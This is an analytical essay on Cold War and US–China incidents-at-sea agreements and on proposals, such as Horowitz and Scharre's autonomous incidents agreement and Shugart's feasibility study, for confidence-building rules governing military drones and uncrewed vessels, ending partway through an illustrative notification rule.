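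According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022), Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, thought about postponing the review. Pentagon civilians had already considered delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, talked them out of it. He argued that the Soviet Union could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for the *Harlan County* incident. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. To show their displeasure, the Americans declined the usual excursions outside the capital.

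Accounts of INCSEA often credit naval professionalism with keeping it out of politics, and there is much truth in this. Officers on both sides knew what a near miss felt like, their own ships were at risk of colliding, and they could discuss seamanship without first settling who was right about Afghanistan. But in 1980 the head of the Navy was among those tempted to skip the meeting, and a lawyer had to explain what would be lost. The fixed date probably helped too, because cancelling a scheduled meeting would have been a political act, whereas a government that has to arrange a new one during a crisis can just fail to do so.

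The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were austere but cordial. Soviet officers who had toured New York and Newport in 1979 visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in suburban Virginia in 1981. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans had raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The second statement is more convincing, because Lehman had little reason to invent an American concession.

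### How well it worked

The usual evidence for INCSEA's success is that incidents became rarer. In 1985 Lehman said their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The same year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published a study called "A Quiet Success for Arms Control" in *International Security*. Bahney and colleagues are sceptical about copying the agreement, but they also conclude that dangerous incidents had declined markedly by the mid-1980s.

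Lehman's remark is the judgement of an official whose department had a stake in the matter, and a reliable count of incidents would be hard to produce. Navies record what their captains choose to report, and the definition of an incident changed in 1972, when the agreement made some previously tolerated behaviour a violation. The US Navy admitted in its 2022 order that its crews were underreporting violations by Russian forces, which weakened its position at the annual meeting. One ship accounted for eight alleged violations in one month of 1980, so a single deployment could also change a yearly total substantially.

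The decline is still credible, because a new complaints procedure should have led crews to report more incidents, and the Soviet Navy was larger and sailed further in the early 1980s than in the late 1960s, which gave the two fleets more chances to meet. The agreement's contribution is harder to judge, because relations between the two countries had also improved by the time they signed it. The early 1980s are the best test, since relations were bad again but the reviews continued.

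The best-known clash of the decade fell outside the agreement. On February 12, 1988, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed within twelve miles of the Crimean coast, and two smaller Soviet warships deliberately bumped them, causing light damage. INCSEA applied to the high seas, but the Soviet Union claimed these waters as its own. The United States held that warships could pass through without permission if they did nothing hostile, while Soviet rules allowed this only on certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. Better signals would not have helped, because the crews understood each other and the Soviet captains were enforcing a legal position that the American captains had come to challenge.

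The two governments settled the law itself in a joint statement in September 1989 that accepted the right of passage. That June, they had also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covered the armed forces in general. The text published by the United Nations (1990) expressly includes the Soviet Border Troops.

Other countries made similar agreements with Moscow, beginning with Britain in 1986. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the United States, though Turkey signed only in 2004, with Russia.

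The original agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the U.S. and Russian navies were still holding their annual review in Moscow in May 2021. By then Russian behaviour had become rougher. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* recounts that Russian fighters harassed the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016, and that a Russian frigate interfered with an American carrier group in the Mediterranean two months later. A forum designed to correct careless seamanship could do little about these encounters if Moscow wanted them to be noticed.

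### The agreements with China

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, three years before the Hainan collision. Like INCSEA, it provided for regular meetings between officers from both sides about safety at sea. But it included none of INCSEA's rules, such as those on how pilots should approach foreign aircraft or the ban on simulated attacks by ships.

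In April 2014 the navies of China, the United States and other Pacific countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code covers safe speeds and distances, the language ships use with each other and what to do when a ship is disabled, as Marine Link reports. It also advises captains against aiming weapons at the ships they meet. That November, the United States and China signed two memoranda, one on notice of major military activities and one on conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. In September 2015 they added detailed rules for encounters in the air.

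| Agreement | Rules of conduct | Regular review of incidents | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet INCSEA, 1972 | Yes, for ships and aircraft | Yes, every year | Yes |
| US–China consultative agreement, 1998 | No | Yes | Yes, but only as a commitment to consult |
| Code for unplanned encounters, April 2014 | Yes, mainly for naval ships | No complaints procedure of its own | No |
| US–China memorandum on encounters, November 2014 | Yes, with detailed air rules from 2015 | Yes, alongside the 1998 meetings | No |

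By 2015 the United States and China had, on paper, agreed to most of the provisions of INCSEA. That October, American officials said the new agreements had helped prevent a repeat of the two worst recent encounters. In December 2013 a Chinese naval ship had forced the cruiser USS Cowpens to manoeuvre to avoid a collision, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter had flown dangerously close to an American patrol aircraft. The officials' claim rested on only fourteen months without such an encounter. If these encounters happened at random about once a year, a gap at least that long would occur roughly 31% of the time.

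The quiet did not last. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a reef in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These are one side's figures, and China blames the encounters on American patrols near its coast.

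That reply points to the main difference from the Soviet case. Both superpowers accepted that the other's warships had a right to be on the high seas and argued only about how they behaved there. China objects to American surveillance within 200 miles of its coast and claims waters in the South China Sea that the United States regards as open to everyone. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) distinguishes the technical risk of ships manoeuvring close together from the political risk of using an encounter to contest the law. Rules of conduct reduce the technical risk, but a captain ordered to drive a foreign ship away creates the political risk on purpose, much as the Soviet captains did off Crimea.

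In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012), a retired Navy lawyer who advised the Pentagon during the talks on the 1998 agreement, opposed a full US–China version of INCSEA. He argued that it would cast the relationship in Cold War terms and treat China's navy as the equal of America's, even though it did not operate around the world as the Soviet Navy had. He also thought the existing collision rules were enough. His point about equality is weaker now that China's fleet is much larger and sails far from home, and the collision rules do not cover a crew that points its missiles at a passing ship. His legal point holds up better. He argued that the law of the sea does not treat gathering intelligence as a use of force, and that an agreement that left this question open would not remove the cause of many encounters.

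Another gap is that the 2014 rules cover navies but not the coastguard and state-linked fishing boats that China often relies on. When Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable south of Hainan in 2009, two trawlers stopped directly in its path. Anthony and colleagues note that talks on naval risk have generally left such forces out, although some are heavily armed.

The meetings under the 1998 agreement have also been fragile. China cancelled them along with other military talks in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. The Pentagon had faced a similar decision about whether to cancel talks over the Harlan County in 1980, and had sent its delegation to Moscow.

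## The proposed agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would do for drones and robot ships roughly what INCSEA did for crewed aircraft and ships. Militaries would agree on how their autonomous systems should behave near foreign forces. This would make strange manoeuvres rarer and give officers on both sides a procedure for finding out whether one was intentional.

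### What the agreement would contain

The agreement would centre on rules of the road for autonomous aircraft and vessels. Horowitz and Scharre left the drafting to states. They wanted the rules written down so that everyone would know what to expect, but thought they could work without being legally binding and could be less formal than INCSEA. States would also tell each other about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. If questions came up, officers from the two militaries would consult, perhaps over a hotline during an incident.

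Suppose a navy wants to send ten autonomous patrol boats to a reef that another country also claims. Under the proposed agreement, it would tell the other country's navy roughly when the boats would arrive. The boats would follow the usual rules for avoiding collisions and stay clear of foreign warships. If one of them cut across a frigate's bow, officers from both navies would talk the same day and compare recordings.

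Horowitz and Scharre list two related measures separately, though a single agreement could include them. Militaries could use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous a vehicle is. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim.

A government without a willing partner could still announce how its machines behave. For example, it could warn that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires at them. If every country programmed its armed machines to "shoot second", no machine would start a fight. Horowitz and Scharre compare the announcement to telling other drivers that you will keep to the right and suggesting that they do the same.

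### Judging a machine by its conduct

The main argument for rules of behaviour is that other countries can see whether a machine follows them. An inspector would have to read a drone's software to find out whether the drone can choose its own targets. Few militaries would allow that, and the owner could change the software the next day. But a frigate's crew can see whether the drone keeps its distance, just as they can with a crewed ship. INCSEA also relied on visible behaviour, so neither navy had to know what the other's captains intended.

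This argument is strongest for everyday behaviour, because there is plenty of evidence about it. A navy that has watched a rival's autonomous boats pass its ships 100 times without a violation can be 95% confident that the boats break the rules in no more than about 3% of such passes. This assumes that the passes are independent and the software has stayed the same. A software update could make this evidence worthless, and the navy would not know that the owner had installed one. New orders can change a crew's behaviour just as suddenly, but an update can also change a whole fleet's behaviour in ways its owner did not intend. The 100 calm passes are also weak evidence of what the boats would do in a crisis, with their radios jammed and hostile aircraft overhead.

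Horowitz and Scharre also drew on maritime prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime. It began in the 12th century, and European states developed it between the 15th and 19th centuries. A warship, or a privateer (a private ship with a government licence to attack enemy trade), could be out of contact for months, so its government had to settle in advance what it was allowed to do. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link is in much the same position. Prize law covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, how much force was acceptable, and what happened to the cargo and crew.

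The comparison leaves out prize courts, which normally had to rule a capture lawful before anyone could sell the ship or its cargo. A captain who ignored the rules could therefore lose the money from the sale. Money can't motivate a drone, and the proposed agreement has no court, so any incentive to follow the rules would have to work on the government that owns the drone. Horowitz and Scharre answer that ideal rules would enforce themselves, because breaking them would hurt the violator. One of their examples is the ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that kills soldiers who surrender will soon face enemies who fight to the death.

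### When governments would keep the rules

Whether governments would follow rules for drones without outside enforcement depends on what they gain by breaking them. In a simple game that illustrates this, two navies each decide whether to follow a rule, such as keeping their drones a safe distance from the other's ships. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with Navy A's listed first, and t is what a navy gets by breaking the rule while the other follows it.

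| | Navy B follows | Navy B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Navy A follows | 3, 3 | 0, t |
| Navy A breaks the rule | t, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the first case, t is 2 because a navy values a closer look at the other side's ships less than calm at sea. If Navy A expects Navy B to follow the rule, A does best to follow it too, because that yields 3 rather than 2. If A expects B to break the rule, A does best to break it too, because that yields 1 rather than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and an agreement only has to move the two navies to the better one, where both follow the rule, which requires no judge or penalties.

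Following the rule does require some trust. If p is the probability that B follows the rule, following it is worth 3p to A and breaking it is worth 2p + (1 − p), so following is better when p is above one half. More generally, if t is A's payoff from breaking the rule while B follows it, p has to be above 1/(4 − t), which is two thirds when t is 2.5. Published rules, advance notice and regular meetings can all raise p, so CBMs are well suited to situations like this.

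Now suppose that t is 5, perhaps because the drones can collect valuable intelligence at close range. Each navy then does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does. If they were to meet only once, the agreement would be worthless, but navies meet again and again. Let each navy follow the rule until the other breaks it and never follow it after that, and let d be the weight a navy gives to the next encounter compared with the present one. Following the rule is at least as good as breaking it when:

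3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.5

The weight d includes the chance of another encounter in which the rule still matters. Even a very patient navy would set d at 0.4 and break the rule if it saw a 60% chance of war before the next encounter. So navies have the least reason to follow the rule when war seems close, which is also when an accident would do the most harm.

In the game, the required weight also depends on how well each side can observe the other's conduct. It rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the other side notices only half of all violations. Never forgiving a violation is also a bad policy towards machines that malfunction, because one software fault would end the agreement for good. Consultation gives the owner a chance to explain and fix the fault, so that the other side does not have to treat it like a deliberate violation.

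Horowitz and Scharre cite submarine warfare as a case in which the temptation was too great. Prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the people aboard to safety before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do this, where even a small gun could sink it, and it had no room for prisoners. In February 1917 Germany let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Its naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. In terms of the game, German leaders thought t was enormous and that the war would end before any punishment could matter. The punishment came in April, when the United States declared war. Governments tried again in 1936 with a protocol that held submarines to the old rules, but on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare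 against Japan.

The failure of prize law is strong evidence against relying on such rules in a major war. Horowitz and Scharre were mainly thinking of peacetime and crises, when a country gains much less by flying a drone too close to a carrier than it would by winning a war. But prize law failed partly because submarines could not obey it without giving up what made them useful. The same problem could arise in peacetime, because a navy that builds a drone to be hard to find will not want to put a light on it.

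### Markings, closed areas and the promise to shoot second

Even a navy willing to mark its drones would have trouble getting others to believe the marks. Horowitz and Scharre mention fighter pilots who tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. That signal is credible because the missiles are really there. But an owner can switch on a green light that means "autonomous" whether or not the drone is autonomous, and may have reasons to lie. For instance, a government planning an attack could mark its drone as autonomous so it could blame the software afterwards.

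Marking autonomous systems is harder when software can change their operating mode. A remotely piloted boat may start steering itself when it loses its radio link, so a painted mark would sometimes be wrong. A light could change with the mode, but the software would control the light, and other countries would have to trust software they cannot inspect.

Accurate marks could also mislead. CNAS (2026) notes that American soldiers were "in the loop" in both Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, but that automation contributed to their misunderstanding of how the system worked. After the second incident, the US military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A foreign crew with a few seconds to interpret a light would know far less about the system than those soldiers did. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more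 dangerous than no signal.

A mark showing only that nobody is aboard would be more useful, because it would stay true whatever the software was doing. UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) similarly suggests that states indicate whether the vessels they report to the UN arms register are uncrewed. This would help other governments follow what a navy is acquiring, but would not help a captain identify a vessel he encounters.

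Closed areas raise a different problem because the most dangerous places are often disputed territory. A government that withdraws its drones from a reef may seem to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect closed areas to work best where both countries already accept that there is a dispute and their forces have ways of avoiding each other.

In 2018, the two Koreas agreed on no-fly zones for drones and crewed aircraft along their land border, which was fairly clear. In December 2022, North Korea flew five drones across the border, and South Korea sent drones north in response. South Korea suspended the zones in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite. The zones at least made the 2022 violation easy to identify, which would be much harder around a disputed reef.

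Horowitz and Scharre also mention other countries' exclusive economic zones, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States would find a ban on drones there hard to accept, because China already objects to American surveillance in its zone and Washington has refused to accept such a ban for ships. As Lee (2026) points out in *Reassessing Coastal State Rights and Jurisdiction under UNCLOS*, states negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without uncrewed systems in mind, so it is of limited help.

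The promise to shoot second is the hardest part to check, because nobody can see how a drone responds to an attack until somebody attacks it. The promise also depends on the drone recognizing an attack correctly. Suppose each drone mistakes something harmless, like a flare, for an attack once in 10,000 encounters, and two countries' armed drones meet 5,000 times a year. Either drone can make the mistake at each meeting, so the chance of at least one wrong shot during the year is about 63%. The other drone, now actually under attack, would then shoot back as promised.

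Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that governments already let captains fire in self-defence, but that a person then decides whether an attack is happening. They also point out that some declarations would not be believable, such as a claim that a machine will start a war if provoked and that no leader can stop it. A believable declaration might well discourage people from shooting at drones, but it could also turn a shot at a drone, which on its own kills nobody, into a gunfight with a crewed ship.

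### The collision over the Black Sea

None of these measures does much to stop a government that breaks the rules on purpose. On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a surveillance drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to Lauren Kahn's account, excerpted in Almendron's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, the jets harassed the drone for nearly half an hour, flying close to it and dumping fuel over its wings and sensors. One then clipped its propeller, and the American operators had to crash it into the sea. Russia later awarded the two pilots medals.

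INCSEA was still in force between the two countries but did not cover the Reaper, because it defines aircraft as "manned" military craft. Its definition of a warship also requires a crew.

Closing this gap would probably not have saved the drone. Russian pilots had harassed crewed American ships for years despite INCSEA, and the medals suggest that Moscow was pleased with the result. A rule covering drones would have given Washington a clearer complaint to bring to the annual review, and it might have made the pilots a little more careful. General Milley said the next day that the harassment was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone that day even without an agreement on drones.

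Less than three months later, Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, again argued for what she called an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Her Foreign Affairs article focuses more on what happens after an accident. Militaries are used to incidents in which people made the decisions, but they have no established procedure for one in which an AI system did. An agreement would provide one, with a basic way to assign responsibility and some ways to back down. She thought the time was right because militaries had begun to use AI, for example in Ukraine, but rules could still influence future systems. She also saw momentum in AI companies' willingness to regulate themselves and in international work on rules for civilian drones.

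The Reaper case is good evidence that existing agreements leave out uncrewed craft, but it is of little use as evidence about machines that make their own decisions. American operators directed everything the drone did, and the Russian pilots knew what they were doing to it. The companies' self-regulation also has little bearing on how a navy's drone steers. The need for a procedure is a better argument, since it applies whether or not anyone can prevent the accident.

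### The 2024 feasibility study

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, examined whether such an agreement was practical. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the organization's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave CNAS $100,000 to study the 2021 idea, and it advised a German fund to donate another $100,000 for a workshop to test it. The workshop took place in Washington in 2023, shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Shugart led the discussion with Scharre, one of the idea's originators. The participants included American officials and officers, foreign diplomatic experts, academics and people from AI companies. One of them thought that more hours had gone into the subject that day than in all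 the years before.

The study covered American and Chinese craft in the air and at sea over the following five to fifteen years. Shugart included all uncrewed systems, autonomous or not. Another navy cannot see the difference, which lies in the software, and many remotely piloted craft will probably be able to act alone when an enemy jams their radio links. Including all uncrewed systems makes the agreement easier to check, but it gives up part of the original aim, which was to reduce doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did.

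Shugart listed what one military could and could not easily verify about another's uncrewed craft. The table compares his findings with the parts of the 2021 proposal.

| Part of the proposal | What another military can check | What it cannot readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | Position, speed and routine conduct | What the craft would do if attacked |
| Information about deployments | Craft that it can detect | How many craft are in the area altogether |
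| Marking | Paint, lights and radio broadcasts | Whether software or a person is in control, and sometimes which country owns the craft |
| Closed or unarmed areas | Whether a visible craft has entered, and visible weapons on some types | Small or stealthy craft, and whether a craft carries nuclear weapons |
| "Shoot second" | Nothing until somebody attacks | The rules of engagement in the software |

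The rules of behaviour are the easiest to verify, which supports Horowitz and Scharre's main argument, and the promise to shoot second is the hardest. Shugart expected verification to be a sensitive subject in any case, because China tends to think that inspections favour the stronger country and that trust must come before them.

He then looked for gaps in the existing US–China agreements, which he preferred to amend rather than replace. The 2014 memorandum on encounters appears to exclude uncrewed warships because it borrows definitions that assume a crew. Legal scholars still debate whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but no rule covers blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its controls. Neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels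 without consent, but this protection may not apply to a drone if it is not a vessel. That gap matters because China seized an American underwater drone in 2016. The ordinary collision rules have similar problems, since they require a lookout at all times.

Shugart's draft provisions would close these gaps in steps:

1. The United States declares that it will apply its existing agreements with China, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, to its uncrewed craft. Allies such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines join in if they can.
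2. The two governments make small changes so that the existing texts cover uncrewed craft. They follow current international guidance as far as practicable until civilian regulators update it.
3. They negotiate new commitments. These include radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft, a ban on blinding or jamming them, safe flying near other aircraft and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. The two sides would also agree on a signal for a craft that has "gone rogue", and on types of area where uncrewed craft would go unarmed during a crisis.

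The signal for a rogue craft comes closest to showing whether a government intended what its craft did. A government could use the signal to cover up an attack, much as it could lie over a hotline. But a warning sent before the craft has done any harm is more convincing than an excuse sent afterwards, because it gives the other side a chance to get out of the way or shoot the craft down, and a government that wanted the attack to succeed would not usually give it that chance.

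An exemption clause weakens the package. In the summary published by CNAS (2024), either government may exempt uncrewed systems from any measure except the ban on nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as it needs to. That ban is among the commitments that Shugart considers hard to verify. The clause would make the agreement easier to sign, and announcing an exemption would at least warn the other side that the rules no longer applied. However, a government would be most likely to use the clause in a crisis.

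### The exercise

The workshop tested these ideas in a tabletop exercise run by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The scenario was set in 2030, during Chinese live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. Participants discussed in groups how the crisis might develop, depending on which CBMs the two governments had already adopted.

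The scenario was dangerous partly because either side might strike early if it mistook an accident for the start of an attack. Shugart argues that in missile-age naval warfare the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, and that Chinese doctrine emphasizes sudden attack.

The exercise suggested that CBMs might do little once a full crisis had begun. Leaders might set them aside to use uncrewed craft as what Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step that is more forceful than a protest but kills nobody. One side could shoot down a drone to show it was serious, and the other could accept the loss. Rules that kept drones out of the crisis would take away this option and leave more dangerous ones.

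Some evidence from outside the exercise supports this. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, President Trump said he had called off strikes because they might have killed 150 people, which would not have been proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. But the same restraint could encourage more attacks on drones. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* asks whether lowering the risk to an attacker's own people makes conflicts more likely to start or strikes more frequent. One exercise cannot settle this, because it can show only what a room of experts expected leaders to do, and leaders in a real crisis would be under pressures that the experts were not.

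The participants also concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted them and then ignored them. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports Shugart's reasons. The United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on Beijing and let Washington shape later negotiations, although Shugart admits in War on the Rocks that it could make China more suspicious. American craft that behaved predictably would also cause fewer accidents, whatever Chinese craft did.

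In the game above, a navy that follows the rule when the other does not gets 0. Shugart's argument implies that it would get more than 1, because it still avoids some accidents and loses almost nothing. If he is right and t is below 3, each navy does better by following the rule whatever the other does, and neither needs an agreement. This is plausible for rules about steering and radio frequencies, but much less so for a promise to send only unarmed drones into a crisis, because a navy that kept that promise when the other did not could lose a fight.

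### Civilian rules for uncrewed craft

Shugart expected military agreements to draw on civilian rules, as INCSEA had drawn on the collision regulations. When he wrote, the International Maritime Organization planned for voluntary guidance on autonomous ships to take effect in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. By mid-2025 it had moved its target for adopting the voluntary code to May 2026, and the mandatory code was not due to take effect until 2032. The code is for cargo ships and would not bind navies, but it could help them settle practical questions, such as who counts as the master of a ship with nobody aboard.

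Baker (2025) concludes that maritime law is unlikely to consistently deter or correct governments that deliberately misuse uncrewed craft in the "grey zone", where states act aggressively without starting a war. Ukraine and Russia have used uncrewed craft as shows of force in the Black Sea, as have the Houthis in the Red Sea. Baker worries most that a state will misjudge how strongly its opponent is willing to respond. A government that watched the United States accept the loss of a Global Hawk and a Reaper might wrongly conclude that it can safely destroy the next American drone.

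## Advance notice, accident reports and openness about testing

Notification regimes, in which states tell each other about certain military activities or accidents, can reduce surprise before two countries' drones meet, while rules for how drones behave help only once they have met. States set up several such regimes during the Cold War, for missile launches, army exercises and nuclear accidents. The AI proposals apply the same idea to autonomous systems and extend it to how a military tests its weapons, which none of the Cold War agreements covered.

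### The Cold War rules

Thirty-five states agreed in Helsinki and Stockholm to the rules on exercises. The other agreements in this table were between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Agreement | What triggered notice | How early | To whom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible nuclear accident, unidentified objects on warning systems, or a missile launch towards the other country | Immediately for incidents; "in advance" for launches | The other government, over the hotline if urgent | Consultations only |
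| Helsinki, 1975 | An exercise with more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | All the other states | Observers, if the host chose to invite them |
| Stockholm, 1986 | An exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, or a landing or parachute drop with at least 3,000 troops | 42 days | All the other states | Observers from 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and drops), and inspections |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Whatever other agreements required | As those agreements required | The other side's centre | Yearly meetings about the link itself |
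| Launch agreement, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | The other side's centre | Consultations only |

The 1971 agreement was for moments when one side might mistake a fault for an attack. Its text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, required each government to tell the other at once about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. Because the duty covered unexplained incidents, a government could not wait until it knew the cause. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. However, each government judged for itself whether an event was serious enough to report, and the other had no way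 to check.

The 1971 rule on missile launches required notice only if the missile would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country, so the Soviet Union could fire a test missile across Siberia to Kamchatka without telling Washington.

The rules on exercises began with similar gaps. Under the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, states agreed to give one another voluntary notice of large exercises, including their purpose, area, dates and the forces taking part. Because the Soviet Union's territory extended beyond Europe, it was expected to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders, so a large one near Moscow needed no notice.

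Negotiators began work on stricter rules in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, they spent the first eighteen months mostly arguing over whether to adopt the declarations Moscow wanted or the concrete measures NATO wanted. The breakthrough came in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its own soil. The new rules covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. NATO had wanted still lower thresholds for notice and observers than those adopted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the thresholds were the main dispute of the last three days, and NATO gave way, though its military advisers did not expect the higher figures to matter much in practice.

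A state that doubted another's compliance could now demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse. The state receiving the demand had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground or the air. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and inspectors had no right to enter naval vessels, military vehicles or aircraft.

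The Stockholm rules also limited what armies could do. A state could hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed it on a calendar sent out by 15 November of the previous year. It had to announce exercises with more than 75,000 troops a year earlier than that. This made it harder to gather an invasion force under cover of training. However, if commanders called out their troops without warning to test their readiness, the state had to give notice only when the exercise began.

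The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were offices in Washington and Moscow that faxed each other the notices required by other agreements, at first only those of missile launches. The centers themselves added no reporting requirements. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* gave them no role in managing crises. It let the two governments agree to add other kinds of notices, which they later did for several arms control treaties. Either side could also send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill. The centers could carry notices about autonomous ships without a new channel.

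The 1988 launch agreement covered every strategic ballistic missile wherever it was heading, which closed a gap in the 1971 agreement. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, a notice gave the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would come down. It stayed valid for four days, so a short delay needed no second message. For a launch from a submarine, the notice could name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the other side could expect the launch without the notice revealing the submarine's position. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement. This is some evidence that notices that take little effort can outlast limits on weapons.

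The 1988 agreement had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them because both countries had satellites that could see a missile launch. An unannounced launch would have alarmed the other side and exposed the breach. The same was broadly true of army exercises, because 13,000 troops are hard to hide. But an accident such as a fault inside a missile silo might never become visible, and in that case the 1971 agreement worked only if the country that owned the missile chose to report it.

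### Deployments and accidents

In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre included a clause on notice of deployments in their proposed autonomous incidents agreement. The rule for submarines suggests how a navy could give such notice without revealing too much. It could announce the sea and the fortnight in which autonomous boats will operate, but not their courses. Even this would tell a rival where to look for boats with nobody aboard to defend them.

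An AI version of the 1971 agreement would require states to report accidents. A navy, for instance, might have to report at once if an autonomous boat fired without an order, entered another country's waters by mistake or stopped responding to its controllers in a disputed area. The original duty to report unexplained incidents would be especially useful, because a navy could say immediately that it had not ordered the action and did not yet know the cause.

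It is difficult to decide which incidents should be reported. Incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion are extremely rare, but drones often lose contact. If each of a navy's 200 drone boats lost its link twice a month, a rule that covered every lost link would produce 4,800 reports a year, and an important one could easily go unread. A rule that covered only serious incidents would avoid this, but the drones' owner would decide which incidents were serious and would have a motive not to report embarrassing failures.

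States could at least agree on a common definition of an AI incident. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest this as a first step, followed by standards for who should share what information with whom. They note that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. These databases would probably miss most military accidents, because such accidents tend to happen far from reporters, and militaries classify the details.

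### Openness about testing

Horowitz and Scharre proposed four measures on test and evaluation (T&E) to slow the race to the bottom on safety.

The easiest measure is for leaders to say publicly that AI systems need rigorous testing. Such a statement is so easy to make that it may not impress a rival, but officials at home who want more time for tests can cite it in arguments with colleagues. Horowitz and Scharre thought it would be more convincing alongside large investments in testing. That seems right, because a government that does not intend to test its weapons has little reason to pay for test ranges and staff.

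Governments could also publish their testing procedures without revealing what a particular weapon can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews, which check whether a new weapon complies with the laws of war. It encourages other countries to carry out such reviews but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. But a published procedure shows little about how strictly anyone follows it. Two navies could publish the same requirement to test a boat "in realistic conditions", and one might run 10,000 trials in storms and under jamming while the other ran 50 on a calm lake. Publishing the results would reveal the difference, but it would also show a rival where the boat fails.

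A third option is a common international standard for testing military AI, perhaps based on civilian standards. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that nobody could enforce or verify it. They expected it mainly to give like-minded countries something to unite around, which would do little to reduce suspicion between the United States and China.

The fourth measure is shared civilian research on AI safety. The precedent offered is the Apollo–Soyuz mission of July 1975, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit two weeks before the Helsinki signing. The mission is better evidence that engineers from rival countries can work together than that such work makes the countries safer. It was a single flight, and relations between the superpowers were poor again within five years.

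### A notification rule for robot boats

A rule for autonomous boats in the style of the Stockholm thresholds might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. A state gives notice when 20 or more uncrewed boats, or five or more armed ones, will operate under one command within 50 nautical miles of a disputed island or reef.
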